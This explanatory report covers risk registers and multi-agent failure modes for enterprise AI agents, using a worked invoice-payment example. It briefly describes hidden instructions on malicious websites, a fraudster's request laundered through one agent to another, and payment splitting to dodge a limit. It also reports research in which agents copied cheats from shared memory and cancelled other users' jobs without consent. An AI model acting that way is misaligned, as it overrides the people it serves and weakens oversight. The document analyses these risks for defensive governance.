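Each entry describes one way something could go wrong. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) recommends writing it as a scenario that includes the source of the problem, the conditions that allow it, the things it affects and the result. In its example, construction work cuts an unprotected cable and leaves a company without its financial systems. "Payment errors" would be a poor entry because it leaves out what causes the errors and what they cost.

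Here is the invoice agent's entry for overpayments at the start of the pilot in the facilities department, with invented figures:

| Field | Entry on 5 January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cause | The agent misreads an invoice or doesn't recognise a second copy of one it has paid |
| Event | The agent pays a supplier too much |
| Consequence | The company loses whatever it can't recover |
| Owner | The head of finance |
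| Likelihood | About 66 overpayments a year |
| Impact | $800 for an average overpayment, of which the company recovers 80% |
| Controls | The $5,000 limit, the match with the purchase order, clerks for doubtful invoices |
| Residual risk | About $10,560 a year |
| Warning indicator | Five or more overpayments in the monthly sample of 200 payments |
| Review date | 13 April 2026 |

NIST calls the product of likelihood and impact the exposure. The 66 overpayments come to $52,800, and the company fails to recover a fifth of that, or $10,560. Some registers also record inherent risk, the risk a company would face if it had done nothing to reduce it. NIST mostly works with the current risk, since nearly every company has already taken some steps, even if small.

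The owner is accountable for the risk but may delegate the daily work. An engineer would be a poor owner here, because engineers can't decide how much money the finance department should be willing to lose.

NIST suggests keeping the register short and recording the reasoning separately, along with the dates of past assessments, the people involved and the assumptions they made. Those assumptions matter when the company moves the agent elsewhere. The 80% recovery rate depends on two facilities clerks who have known the suppliers for years and can phone them. A manager in another country who saw only the percentage would have no reason to doubt it.

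### The inventory behind the register

The register can only cover agents the company knows about. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of its voluntary framework for managing AI risks, calls for an inventory of AI systems. IMDA recommends that each agent have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and that one central system issue and track all identities and permissions. The company can also use this system to remove identities it no longer needs, because an unused agent may still have permission to do things like pay invoices.

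A central system lists only the agents that somebody registered, and about a quarter of the companies in EY's September poll could not detect the others. Employees introduce some unregistered agents by connecting a personal AI account to company data, and vendors add others to software the company already uses. According to IMDA, the drug company MSD by default restricts agents inside bought software to that vendor's own product, which limits the damage from any that MSD has not yet assessed.

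To find the rest, a company can check records such as network traffic to model vendors, access keys for internal databases and expense claims for AI subscriptions. Comparing two separate searches also gives a rough estimate of how many agents both missed. Suppose the network search finds 40 unregistered agents, the search of access keys finds 30, and 20 appear in both. The second search found half of the agents found by the first, so it probably finds about half of all unregistered agents, which suggests a total of 60. The two searches found 50 different agents, so about ten remain. This estimate is likely to be too low, because an agent that is hard to find by one method is often hard to find by the other.

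### Organising by use case or by capability

A register organised by use case has a page for each job, such as paying invoices or answering customers. Managers can easily check its risk ratings because they know the work. For example, according to IMDA, the business automation company Dayos scored every type of IT support request before its support agent went live. It rated how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

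With 200 agents, the same risk appears on dozens of pages in slightly different words. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, propose organising the register by what an agent can do. Their Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, developed at GovTech Singapore, works in four steps:

1. The development team declares the agent's capabilities from a list of 13, which includes business transactions, internet access and running code. Several search tools count as one capability, while a single tool may provide several.
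2. The team looks up the risks. As GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* site explains, some baseline risks apply to every agent, and each capability adds its own. Every risk must have a source in the agent, a way of failing (the agent errs, an outsider manipulates it or a tool breaks) and a resulting harm.
3. The team rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and sets aside those below the organisation's thresholds.
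4. The team applies the controls attached to the risks that remain. Some are mandatory, others are standard but adaptable, and a third group is for high-risk systems.

Khoo and colleagues work through two imaginary agents. One researches topics on the web and has 38 applicable risks, of which 10 pass the thresholds and lead to 17 controls. The other builds web applications for people who can't program. It has 48 applicable risks, of which 25 pass, partly because its owner set a lower threshold for likelihood.

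For the invoice agent, the business transactions capability adds two risks to the register: transactions outside the agent's authority and leaked payment credentials. If an engineer gave the agent a web search tool to look up unknown suppliers, the tool would add the risk that a malicious website contains hidden instructions. The company would see this risk before the tool went live, even if nobody in finance had heard of such attacks.

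Neither of the two transaction risks covers an ordinary duplicate payment, because paying a $1,200 invoice twice is within the agent's authority and needs no stolen credentials. A general risk about unreliable models covers it but is not specific to invoices, so finance staff would still need to describe the problem themselves. Khoo and colleagues also state that risks from combinations of capabilities commonly remain after controls, and that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) also starts from capabilities, using a financial trading agent as its example, and matches them to a list of risks compiled at MIT.

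A company can combine the two approaches by writing one shared entry for each capability and rating it separately for each use. If a new kind of attack through web pages appears, the security team edits one entry and gets a list of every agent that reads web pages. Shared entries also reveal losses that would look trivial if each agent were assessed alone. Suppose 120 agents use the same model, and each year there is a 10% chance of a faulty version that would cost each agent's department $2,000. Separate entries would each show an expected loss of $200 a year, while a single entry for the model would show a 10% chance of losing $240,000 at once. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft guide for NIST, similarly recommends feeding technology risk registers into a risk profile for the whole enterprise.

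### Events that reopen an entry

IMDA groups the reasons for a review into technical changes, changes in the business, declining performance and new legal requirements. For the overpayment entry, the company could use this list:

| Event | Example | What to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| New function | Marketing starts to use the agent | Volume, and the error rate on freelancers' invoices |
| New tool or permission | The agent gains the right to edit suppliers' bank details | The largest possible loss, and any new capability |
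| Change of model | The vendor retires the current version | The error rate |
| Incident or near miss | The agent pays an invoice twice, but the bank rejects the second payment | Whether a control worked or the company was lucky |
| Breached indicator | The monthly sample contains six overpayments | The error rate and its cause |
| New link to another agent | A procurement agent starts to create the purchase orders | Whether the order is still an independent check |

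Near misses are easy to overlook because they cost nothing. If the bank rejected a duplicate payment only because the supplier had closed its account, none of the company's own controls stopped it, and the likelihood recorded in the risk register may be too low.

Two widely used frameworks also call for reassessment. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for managing AI in an organisation, and companies can seek certification against it. Europe adopted it unchanged as a European standard in March 2026. According to Cyberday's *Evaluation of AI-related risks*, a compliance vendor's summary, an organisation must assess AI risks at regular intervals using a defined method, reassess them when someone proposes or makes a significant change, and record the results. ISO 42001 Consultant, an advisory site, also counts changes in regulation and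 in where a system operates as significant. CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a law firm's note on the related standard for impact assessments, gives similar triggers.

NIST's framework is voluntary and describes outcomes rather than requirements. Under these outcomes, organisations plan periodic reviews and set their frequency, track known and unexpected risks using the system's performance in real use, document the risks that remain, and have a process for managing changes. NIST has published a comparison that matches its outcome on periodic review to the ISO clauses on risk and impact assessment. NIST is revising the framework.

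Both texts let the organisation set the interval and largely decide which changes matter. As a starting point, IMDA suggests a light review for minor changes such as refined instructions, a full review for a new model or more autonomy, and an immediate reassessment for changes that affect high-stakes decisions. But even a small edit can have large effects, as the decline of Claude Code showed, so the company should sort changes by what they could affect rather than by how many words or settings they alter.

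The word "proposes" in Cyberday's summary matters because an assessment made after an administrator has raised the payment limit may come too late. The company can set its permission system to block the change until the risk's owner has signed a revised register entry. Updates the company has approved in advance need only a dated note, unless an indicator changes afterwards.

### One entry, three revisions

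The owner of the overpayment entry estimates the loss with this formula:

expected yearly loss = payments × error rate × average overpayment × (1 − share recovered)

| Revision | Payments a year | Error rate | Average overpayment | Share recovered | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January: pilot | 11,000 | 0.6% | $800 | 80% | $10,560 |
| 13 April: current payments | 11,000 | 0.5% | $800 | 80% | $8,800 |
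| 13 April: proposed payments of $5,000 to $20,000 | 480 | 1% | $6,000 | 80% | $5,760 |
| 6 July: facilities | 11,000 | 0.5% | $800 | 80% | $8,800 |
| 6 July: Germany, before new controls | 24,000 | 1.5% | $800 | 60% | $115,200 |

**5 January 2026, pilot.** The agent receives about 12,000 invoices a year and pays roughly 11,000 of them itself. The owner estimates the expected annual loss using an error rate of 0.6%, the highest rate consistent with the approval test of 500 invoices. The estimate is below the $12,000 a year that the head of finance is willing to accept, so the pilot goes ahead.

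**13 April 2026, higher payment limit** Clerks have now rechecked 600 payments and found three errors, so the owner lowers the estimated error rate to 0.5%. The facilities manager asks to raise the limit from $5,000 to $20,000, which would let the agent pay another 40 invoices a month. Nobody has tested the agent on invoices this large, which often have many lines and cover partial deliveries, so the owner assumes an error rate of 1% for them.

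The change would increase the number of payments by 4% but the expected loss by 65%, to $14,560. It would save clerks about 80 hours a year, worth $3,200 at $40 an hour. Even if clerks made a fifth as many errors on the same invoices, the agent would cause about $4,600 more in losses than they would. The company therefore keeps the $5,000 limit. The agent prepares the larger payments and a clerk approves each one, which produces the missing evidence on the agent's error rate. At 40 invoices a month, the company would need seven and a half months without an error to rule out a rate above 1%.

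**6 July 2026, second country.** The company plans to extend the agent to its German subsidiary, where the agent would pay 24,000 invoices a year. In a trial, clerks checked 400 German payments before they went out and found six errors, or 1.5%. The local staff have worked with the suppliers for less time and expect to recover only 60% of overpayments.

The German payments would have an expected loss of $115,200 a year. That is six times the $19,200 expected at domestic error and recovery rates, because the error rate is three times as high and the share of money lost is twice as high. With the facilities department included, the total would be $124,000.

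The company decides to have a clerk confirm every German payment for now. If clerks catch nine errors in ten, the German loss falls to $11,520 and the total to $20,320. The head of finance raises the acceptable loss to $25,000 because the agent now makes more than three times as many payments, and records this decision in the entry. Without that record, a later reader might think the risk had always been within the limit.

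The estimate now depends mainly on how many errors the clerks catch. If they caught only half, the total would be $66,400. The owner therefore adds a second warning indicator: the share of deliberately planted errors that clerks catch. If that share falls below 90%, the entry reopens.

### Do risk matrices rank risks badly?

Instead of dollar figures, many registers use a risk matrix, a grid that plots likelihood against impact, often with scores from 1 to 5 and colours from green to red. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that matrices were popular in fields from highway construction to counterterrorism, although little rigorous research had tested whether they improve decisions. One limitation Talbot (2018) lists from Cox's article is that a matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

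The invoice company could easily run into this problem. Suppose a likelihood score of 2 means a chance of 1% to 10% a year, and 4 means 40% to 80%. An impact score of 3 covers losses of $10,000 to $100,000, and 4 covers losses of $100,000 to $1 million.

| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss | Matrix score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks payroll data | 9% | $900,000 | 2 × 4 = 8 | $81,000 |
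| Late payments lead to penalties | 45% | $12,000 | 4 × 3 = 12 | $5,400 |

The matrix puts the late payments first, although the leak's expected loss is 15 times as large. Risks with the same score can differ even more. A 1% chance of losing $100,000 and a 10% chance of losing $1 million fall into the same square, but the second has 100 times the expected loss.

Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains when a risk matrix agrees with a numerical ranking. One condition is that every risk in the highest category must be larger than every risk in the lowest. A matrix can meet this condition and still wrongly rank risks in neighbouring categories.

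The thresholds in the GovTech framework can also exclude catastrophic risks. The organisation with the research agent treats a risk as relevant only if its impact is at least 3 and its likelihood at least 4. A catastrophic failure with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 would not require explicit controls. A company that uses the framework should add a rule that treats every risk with the highest impact as relevant, however unlikely it is.

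Talbot, a risk practitioner, accepts that matrices can mislead inexperienced or biased users but defends them because they help people in a workshop concentrate on the most important risks, and because the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. That is a good reason to use a matrix to start a conversation, but a weaker one for using it to decide whether an agent may pay $20,000 without approval.

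*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for fully quantitative assessments that use ranges and probability distributions. A single figure can look more certain than it is. With three errors in 600 payments, the true error rate in facilities could be from about 0.1% to 1.5%, which puts the yearly loss between $1,800 and $26,000. The original $12,000 limit falls inside that range, so the company needs a larger sample to know whether the loss is within the limit. The German estimate ranges from roughly $40,000 to $250,000 before the new control. Even the lowest figure is far above the limit, so the company can act without waiting for more data.

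Expected loss can also hide important differences between years. A payroll leak would cost nothing in most years and $900,000 in a bad one. A company that could not survive a $900,000 loss should record that figure next to the average.

Official guidance also favours numbers. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), which announced Witte's draft, recommends describing technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with other risks. Neither this expert advice nor the mathematical proof that matrices can rank risks wrongly shows that companies with quantified registers lose less money. But a company can at least check a quantified entry against what happens. The facilities entry predicts about 55 overpayments a year, which the company can compare with the number it finds.

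### Does the register become paperwork?

A large register can take a lot of time and have little effect on the agents. If each of the company's 200 agents had ten entries and staff spent 15 minutes a quarter on each entry, the reviews would take 2,000 hours a year, about one full-time job. Staff under that pressure might copy the old rating and change the date. According to Airia, an AI vendor, one warning sign is that every system gets a "medium" rating and the controls are the same whatever the rating.

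The company can check whether its risk register affects decisions by asking which ones its entries changed in the past year. Because of the overpayment entry, the company left a payment limit unchanged and added a clerk's approval in Germany. Dayos uses the scores to decide what the agent may do alone. In its account of Dayos, IMDA reports lower software costs but doesn't say whether the scores led to fewer mistakes.

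Reviewing less serious risks less often also saves time. Suppose the company reviews the 200 most serious entries every quarter for half an hour each and the next 600 once a year for 15 minutes each. It reopens the other 1,200 only when one of the events in the table occurs. The scheduled work falls from 2,000 hours a year to 550. MSD applies a similar idea to approvals. It divides agents into five levels of agency, with a quick process for the lowest levels and architecture reviews for the highest.

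Monitoring can then update many of the figures automatically. Each month, the software adds the result of the clerks' sample to the overpayment entry and recalculates the expected loss. If the sample of 200 payments contains five or more errors, the software reopens the entry and messages its owner. If the true error rate stays at 0.5%, this will happen by chance about once in 23 years. If the rate rises to 2%, it will take about three months on average, so the company should still reopen the entry immediately after a change of model or another known event.

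Few companies could do this for all their agents today, judging by EY's December survey. The feed can also fail unnoticed. If clerks stop sending in their results, the software might record zero errors, which looks like an improvement. A missing result should therefore reopen the entry, as a bad one would.

Indicators track only risks that somebody has already written down. NIST's framework also recommends that organisations look for unanticipated risks and give users and affected people a way to report problems. At the invoice company, a clerk may notice that suppliers have started writing invoices to suit the agent, or a freelancer may complain about a payment that never came. Someone has to read these reports and decide whether each fits an existing entry or needs a new one.

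## What changes when agents are connected to one another?

In a multi-agent system, two or more agents pass work, information or authority to one another. Connecting agents lets a company automate a whole process, such as ordering supplies and paying for them, but it also means that one agent's mistake can become another agent's input. A failure that spreads like this is called a cascade. Assessing each agent separately can easily miss a cascade, because every agent after the first may be following its instructions correctly.

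The invoice company now adds two agents. A procurement agent reads suppliers' quotes and creates purchase orders, and a supplier-enquiry agent answers suppliers' questions about orders and payments. Each passed its own tests before launch.

### Three ways to connect agents

IMDA's framework describes three basic ways to arrange agents. In a sequential arrangement, each agent finishes its part and passes the result to the next. The procurement agent creates an order, the invoice agent pays the invoice for it, and the enquiry agent explains the payment to the supplier. People can follow the sequence easily, but each agent depends on the ones before it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting system in which the later stages gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

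In a supervisor arrangement, one agent divides the work, assigns it to other agents and combines their results. The supervisor can detect when two results conflict, but if it misunderstands the task, every agent below it will work on the wrong thing.

In a swarm, agents work at the same time and hand tasks directly to one another. If a supplier complains about a missing payment, the enquiry agent might ask the invoice agent to investigate, and the invoice agent might ask the procurement agent to correct the order. The path differs from case to case, so the company can't list every sequence of actions in advance.

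The agents may also belong to different companies, as when a supplier's billing agent writes to the invoice company's enquiry agent. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies the failures that occur when agents have separate owners and private information. One is "delegation without integration", which resembles the problem of one agent ignoring what another has told it. Each company would hold only its own agent's trace, so neither could reconstruct the failure alone.

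### One wrong price, three agents

Suppose a maintenance firm offers to service the company's lifts for $3,600 a year, paid in quarterly instalments of $900. The procurement agent misreads the quote and creates an order for $3,600 a quarter. The firm's billing software copies prices from its customers' orders, so it sends an invoice for $3,600. The invoice agent pays it because it matches the order and is under $5,000.

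A bookkeeper at the maintenance firm then asks whether the amount is right. The enquiry agent finds $3,600 in both the order and the payment, replies that the amount is correct and closes the enquiry. The company overpays by $2,700 a quarter, or $10,800 a year.

The order, the invoice and the payment record agree, but they repeat the same misreading of the supplier's quote. The company's monitoring would miss the error because the clerks who recheck 200 payments a month compare each invoice with its order. When people wrote the orders, an order was independent evidence of what the company had agreed to pay. The procurement agent weakened that evidence, even though nobody changed the invoice agent. To find such errors, the clerks need to compare some payments with the supplier's original quote.

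McKinsey gives a similar example from lending. An agent that processes credit data mistakes an applicant's debt for income. A second agent calculates a credit score from the incorrect data, and a third approves a loan that the lender should have refused. If the applicant earns $50,000 and owes $20,000, the scoring agent would receive an income of $70,000 and no debt. If the approval agent receives only the score, it can't discover the mistake. The lender has to check the data at the first step or give the approval agent the original documents.

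### How small error rates combine

Suppose a process has 20 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time. If the failures are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the whole process succeeds 0.99²⁰ = 82% of the time. A company that processes 20,000 invoices a month would get about 3,640 wrong results. If a check after each step catches and corrects four errors in five, the failure rate per step falls to 0.2%. The process then succeeds 0.998²⁰ = 96% of the time, which leaves about 780 wrong results.

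The second figure assumes that the checks introduce no errors. Both figures may be too pessimistic, because later steps sometimes correct earlier mistakes and because mistakes tend to cluster in difficult cases. In the extreme case, all 20 steps would fail on the same 1% of invoices and the other 99% would be right.

Clustering helps a chain of steps, but it makes a second reviewer less useful. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of errors, and an error gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, 10% × 10% = 1% of errors get through. If the second reviewer misses 60% of what the first missed, 10% × 60% = 6% get through. The second reviewer then catches only 40% of the errors the first missed, when the company may have expected 90%.

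The number of possible interactions also grows quickly. Fifty agents form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, and the company's 200 agents form 19,900. These are upper limits on direct links, since most pairs will never exchange a message, but nobody can test every combination. Agents without a direct link can still affect each other if they share a model, a database or a budget.

### Models that fail together

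Experiments with language models suggest that several models provide much less independent checking than their number implies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. For each of 1,000 questions, Kohli compared the models' majority vote with the majority view of 100 people.

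The models' vote was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model scored 71.8%. If the models had made their mistakes independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli used this figure to estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation. With nine models, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. If two invoice reviewers who each miss 10% of errors had this correlation, about 4.5% of errors would get past both. Many of Kohli's questions were ambiguous enough for people to disagree, so the correlation could differ for invoices.

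Average correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times as many as expected from the correlations between pairs. No vote among these models, and no system for picking the best one for each problem, could have scored above 94.8%. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, so the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

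When two models are both wrong, they also often give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both failed a multiple-choice question in one large dataset, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With random choice, they would have matched a third of the time. The 60% covers only questions that both models failed, so it doesn't show that a second model misses 60% of what the first misses, as in the invented example above. But a company shouldn't treat two matching answers as proof that the answer is right. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models from different companies, so replacing old models with better ones may make their remaining errors more alike.

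The same problem appears in forecasting and finance. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 forecasting questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes 21 agents that each build an investment portfolio by a different method. The paper warns that if all the agents use one model, their apparent variety could turn into "a single hidden bet". It recommends mixing models from different sources and combining them with conventional calculations that don't depend on a language model.

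Agents can also interfere with each other by making identical choices. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of nine agents chose between services. With two of the models, groups did much worse when all their agents received the same random number than when each received a different one, although the agents chose each service about equally often overall. Something similar could happen if nine copies of the invoice agent saw that one clerk was free and all sent their doubtful invoices there.

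### Authority, shared memory and conflicting goals

An agent can gain authority through another agent without any change to its own permissions. The enquiry agent has no right to make payments, but it can send requests to the invoice agent. Suppose a criminal posing as a supplier writes to the enquiry agent and asks for payment to a new bank account. If the enquiry agent passes this on as an internal request, the invoice agent may trust it more than it would an email from a stranger. The request should therefore carry a record of who first made it, and the invoice agent should have no more authority over that request than the original sender.

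Permissions that are harmless separately can also become dangerous in combination. Companies normally divide adding a supplier, ordering goods and paying among different employees, so that no one can send money to an invented firm alone. If the procurement agent can add suppliers and create orders, and the invoice agent pays every small invoice that matches an order, the two agents can complete the whole process without a person. Someone assessing each agent separately might still consider its permissions reasonable.

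The same is true of a series of actions. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, point out that one transfer of $4,800 may be normal, but five in a row to the same destination are a sign that someone is splitting payments to avoid a limit. At the invoice company, five such payments would move $24,000 without a clerk's approval. If several agents each made one, no single agent's trace would reveal the pattern. Marín and Chaudhary propose checks on sequences of actions, but they haven't yet tested how well their framework works in practice.

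Shared memory can make a mistake last longer. After answering the bookkeeper, the enquiry agent might save a note that the lift contract costs $3,600 a quarter. The procurement agent could find this note the following year and treat a new quote at that price as normal. Vaid's experiments, in which agents copied cheats from a shared record of earlier work, suggest that bad behaviour can spread in the same way. If a team corrects the original order, it also needs to find and remove every note that repeats the error.

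Finally, agents may have instructions that each make sense alone but conflict. The company might tell the enquiry agent to resolve complaints within a day, and the invoice agent to hold any payment that looks doubtful. If a complaint is about a held payment, the quickest way for the enquiry agent to resolve it is to get the payment released. Unless somebody has decided which goal comes first, the outcome may depend on which agent acts last.

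### Who takes responsibility in a team of agents?

Teams of people sometimes fail because everyone assumes someone else will deal with a problem. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it also affects agents that share a goal and use the same model.

In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. The test data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Catching enough cases meant treating at least 27 of the 100 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each, which comes to at least $1,445 a patient.

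Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, and ran most combinations of model and arrangement about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 but only about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In a second task, agents wrote a program that recommends news articles and had to balance the number of views against the amount of misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave on one task from a model's results alone, or even from a team's results on another task.

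Most of the remedies the researchers tried were unreliable. Reviews by separate reviewers, by other programmers or by the manager didn't consistently close the gap, with or without special instructions about safety. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models on the sepsis task. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety didn't close the gap on that task either.

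In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements, and one agent became safety lead, with the authority to correct any part of the program. This brought teams into the range of single agents on the sepsis task. On the news task, it brought most models within a few points of single agents, but Opus 4.6 remained eight points behind.

To find out why, the researchers had a model read the traces and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task. Many agents stayed within their assigned part even when they saw a problem elsewhere, which is often what a company wants from an agent.

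The study used only Claude models and deliberately forced a choice between two goals, so ordinary work may produce smaller gaps. Its solution, an agent that can change everything, could also do a lot of damage if the agent makes a mistake or someone takes control of it. The invoice company could instead give a lead agent the right to test the whole process and hold payments, but not to make them. The experiments didn't include this weaker version.

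### What happens when agents serve different people?

The agents in the sepsis task worked for one employer, but agents in a large company often work for different departments that compete for money, staff time or access to a system. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) created 77 such scenarios and tested up to five models. It compared a coordinator, a single agent serving everyone, with teams in which each person had a separate agent.

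In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget for running AI jobs overnight. The agents had to work out from the users' requests which jobs mattered most. Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result as a coordinator, 30% as a team of agents that could send messages, and 7% as a team that couldn't. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

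GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or reduced other users' jobs without consent, from 3.9 to 7.1 times a run depending on the model, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a company that monitored only total output could mistake it for good coordination.

More communication didn't always help. In a second setting, agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic and rebooked the patients they displaced. With four of the five models, teams without direct messages did at least as well as teams with them, partly because all agents could read the shared patient notes. For most of the patients that Opus 5 teams failed to book in time, at least one agent had all the necessary information. The agents often booked a later appointment to avoid displacing a routine one.

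In a third setting, agents placed group orders and made group bookings. One user had a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94% of runs, other agents sent this request to the agent that placed the order, but it reached that agent's input before the agent acted in only 47% to 67% of runs. At the invoice company, the enquiry agent might similarly warn that an invoice is a duplicate when the invoice agent is already paying it.

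Paliskara and colleagues found a remedy for each setting, but none worked in all of them. The table combines their results with those of Srinivasan and colleagues.

| Remedy | Where it helped | Where it did little |
|---|---|---|
| A lead agent | Sharing the job budget; the sepsis task with most models | Group orders: when only a lead could place the order, Opus 5 kept the request in 47% of repeated failures, compared with 46% without a lead |
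| Clear shared rules | The clinic: success rose from 71% to 95% with Opus 5 | Group orders: rules against overriding others helped, but teams stayed well behind the coordinator |
| Messages between agents | Sharing the job budget: 30% instead of 7% with Opus 5 | The clinic, with most models |
| Agents reviewing each other's work | No reliable benefit | The sepsis and news tasks |
| A block on acting before reading all messages | Group orders: 73% of repeated failures kept the request, compared with 46% without the block | Not tested elsewhere |

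The last remedy is the easiest to apply to the invoice agent. The payment system can refuse a payment while a message about that invoice remains unread, even if the agent has forgotten its instructions. The company still has to limit who can send such messages, or anyone could delay a payment by sending a stream of them.

### When do teams of agents do better?

The tests above mostly looked for failures, so they are weak evidence of how often a team is worth having. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four types of team in 260 combinations of task, model and arrangement. The teams and the single agents had the same tools and roughly the same total computing budget.

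Two of the teams roughly match the supervisor and swarm arrangements. In the independent arrangement, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without checking them. The hybrid arrangement combined a supervisor with direct messages between the other agents. The table shows average success rates across models, some calculated from the relative changes in the study.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
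|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63%, supervisor | 55%, independent |
| Research on the web | 32% | 35%, swarm | 21%, independent |
| Common office tasks | 63% | 66%, swarm | 56%, independent |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51%, hybrid | 44%, independent |
| Tasks on a computer's command line | 34% | 35%, independent | 28%, supervisor |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35%, hybrid | 17%, independent |

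Teams did best on financial analysis because agents could study news, official filings and a company's operations at the same time. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before, and teams spent much of their budget on unnecessary messages. One agent might look up a recipe and another check a list of materials that every agent could already see. Across all tasks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

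In the study, teams of agents usually brought little benefit when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The invoice agent handles about 95% of invoices correctly, so a team of invoice agents is unlikely to improve accuracy much. The company may still have good reasons to connect agents with different jobs, such as saving staff time. The exact threshold may not hold for current models, because the study used models from 2025 and its software and command-line tests covered only 20 tasks per combination.

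Kim, Gu and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and teams with a supervisor by a factor of 4.4. These figures use the traces to estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. But the share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high as for a single agent.

In an earlier study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues had six experts examine traces from seven popular systems, whose failure rates ranged from 41% to 87% of tasks. The final version covers more than 1,600 traces and divides 14 types of failure into poor system design, misunderstandings between agents and weak checking of results. In one system, an additional check raised the success rate by 15.6 percentage points. The models were from 2024 or earlier, so the failure rates are out of date, but the categories are still a useful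 list of things to test.

Much larger teams of agents have since done impressive work. Paliskara and colleagues note that OpenAI used one to obtain its 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematics suits such teams because others can check a proof without trusting the agents that wrote it. A company can check an agent's purchase order in the same way only if it keeps the original quote.

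### How to map the connections

The company can start by listing what each agent receives from others and what it assumes about that information. For the three agents, the list might look like this:

| From | To | What passes between them | What the receiving agent assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement agent | Invoice agent | Orders and prices | The order shows what the company agreed to pay |
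| Invoice agent | Enquiry agent | Payment records | The company paid the right amount |
| Enquiry agent | Invoice agent | Requests to reconsider a payment | The request came from the real supplier |
| Invoice agent | Procurement agent | Past payments, for comparing prices | Past prices were correct |

The procurement and invoice agents form a loop. If the company pays $3,600 a quarter for lift maintenance once, that price will look normal when the procurement agent reads the next quote. The map should also include models, memories, databases and budgets that several agents share, because these can cause agents to fail together even if they never message each other.

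The company can draw part of the map from the agents' configuration files, but it should compare the map with traces of real work, because agents in a swarm may use links that nobody planned. To make this comparison, the company needs every agent's traces to include a common reference number for each purchase, so that an engineer can connect an order, a payment and a reply to the supplier.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose keeping such a map in software and using it to control the agents. Each agent must register the agents it depends on before it can run. If one fails a safety check, the software blocks all agents that depend on it, directly or through others. They tried this on an imaginary inventory of 17 agents. When one agent failed, the software blocked the six that depended on it, and the other ten kept running.

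These numbers follow from the links Narayanan and Nagaraj put into the simulation. They also simulated the drift their monitor was supposed to detect, so a company can't tell from the results how well the method would work with real agents. The basic rule also assumes there are no loops. Narayanan and Nagaraj list hidden loops as a practical complication, and the invoice company already has one.

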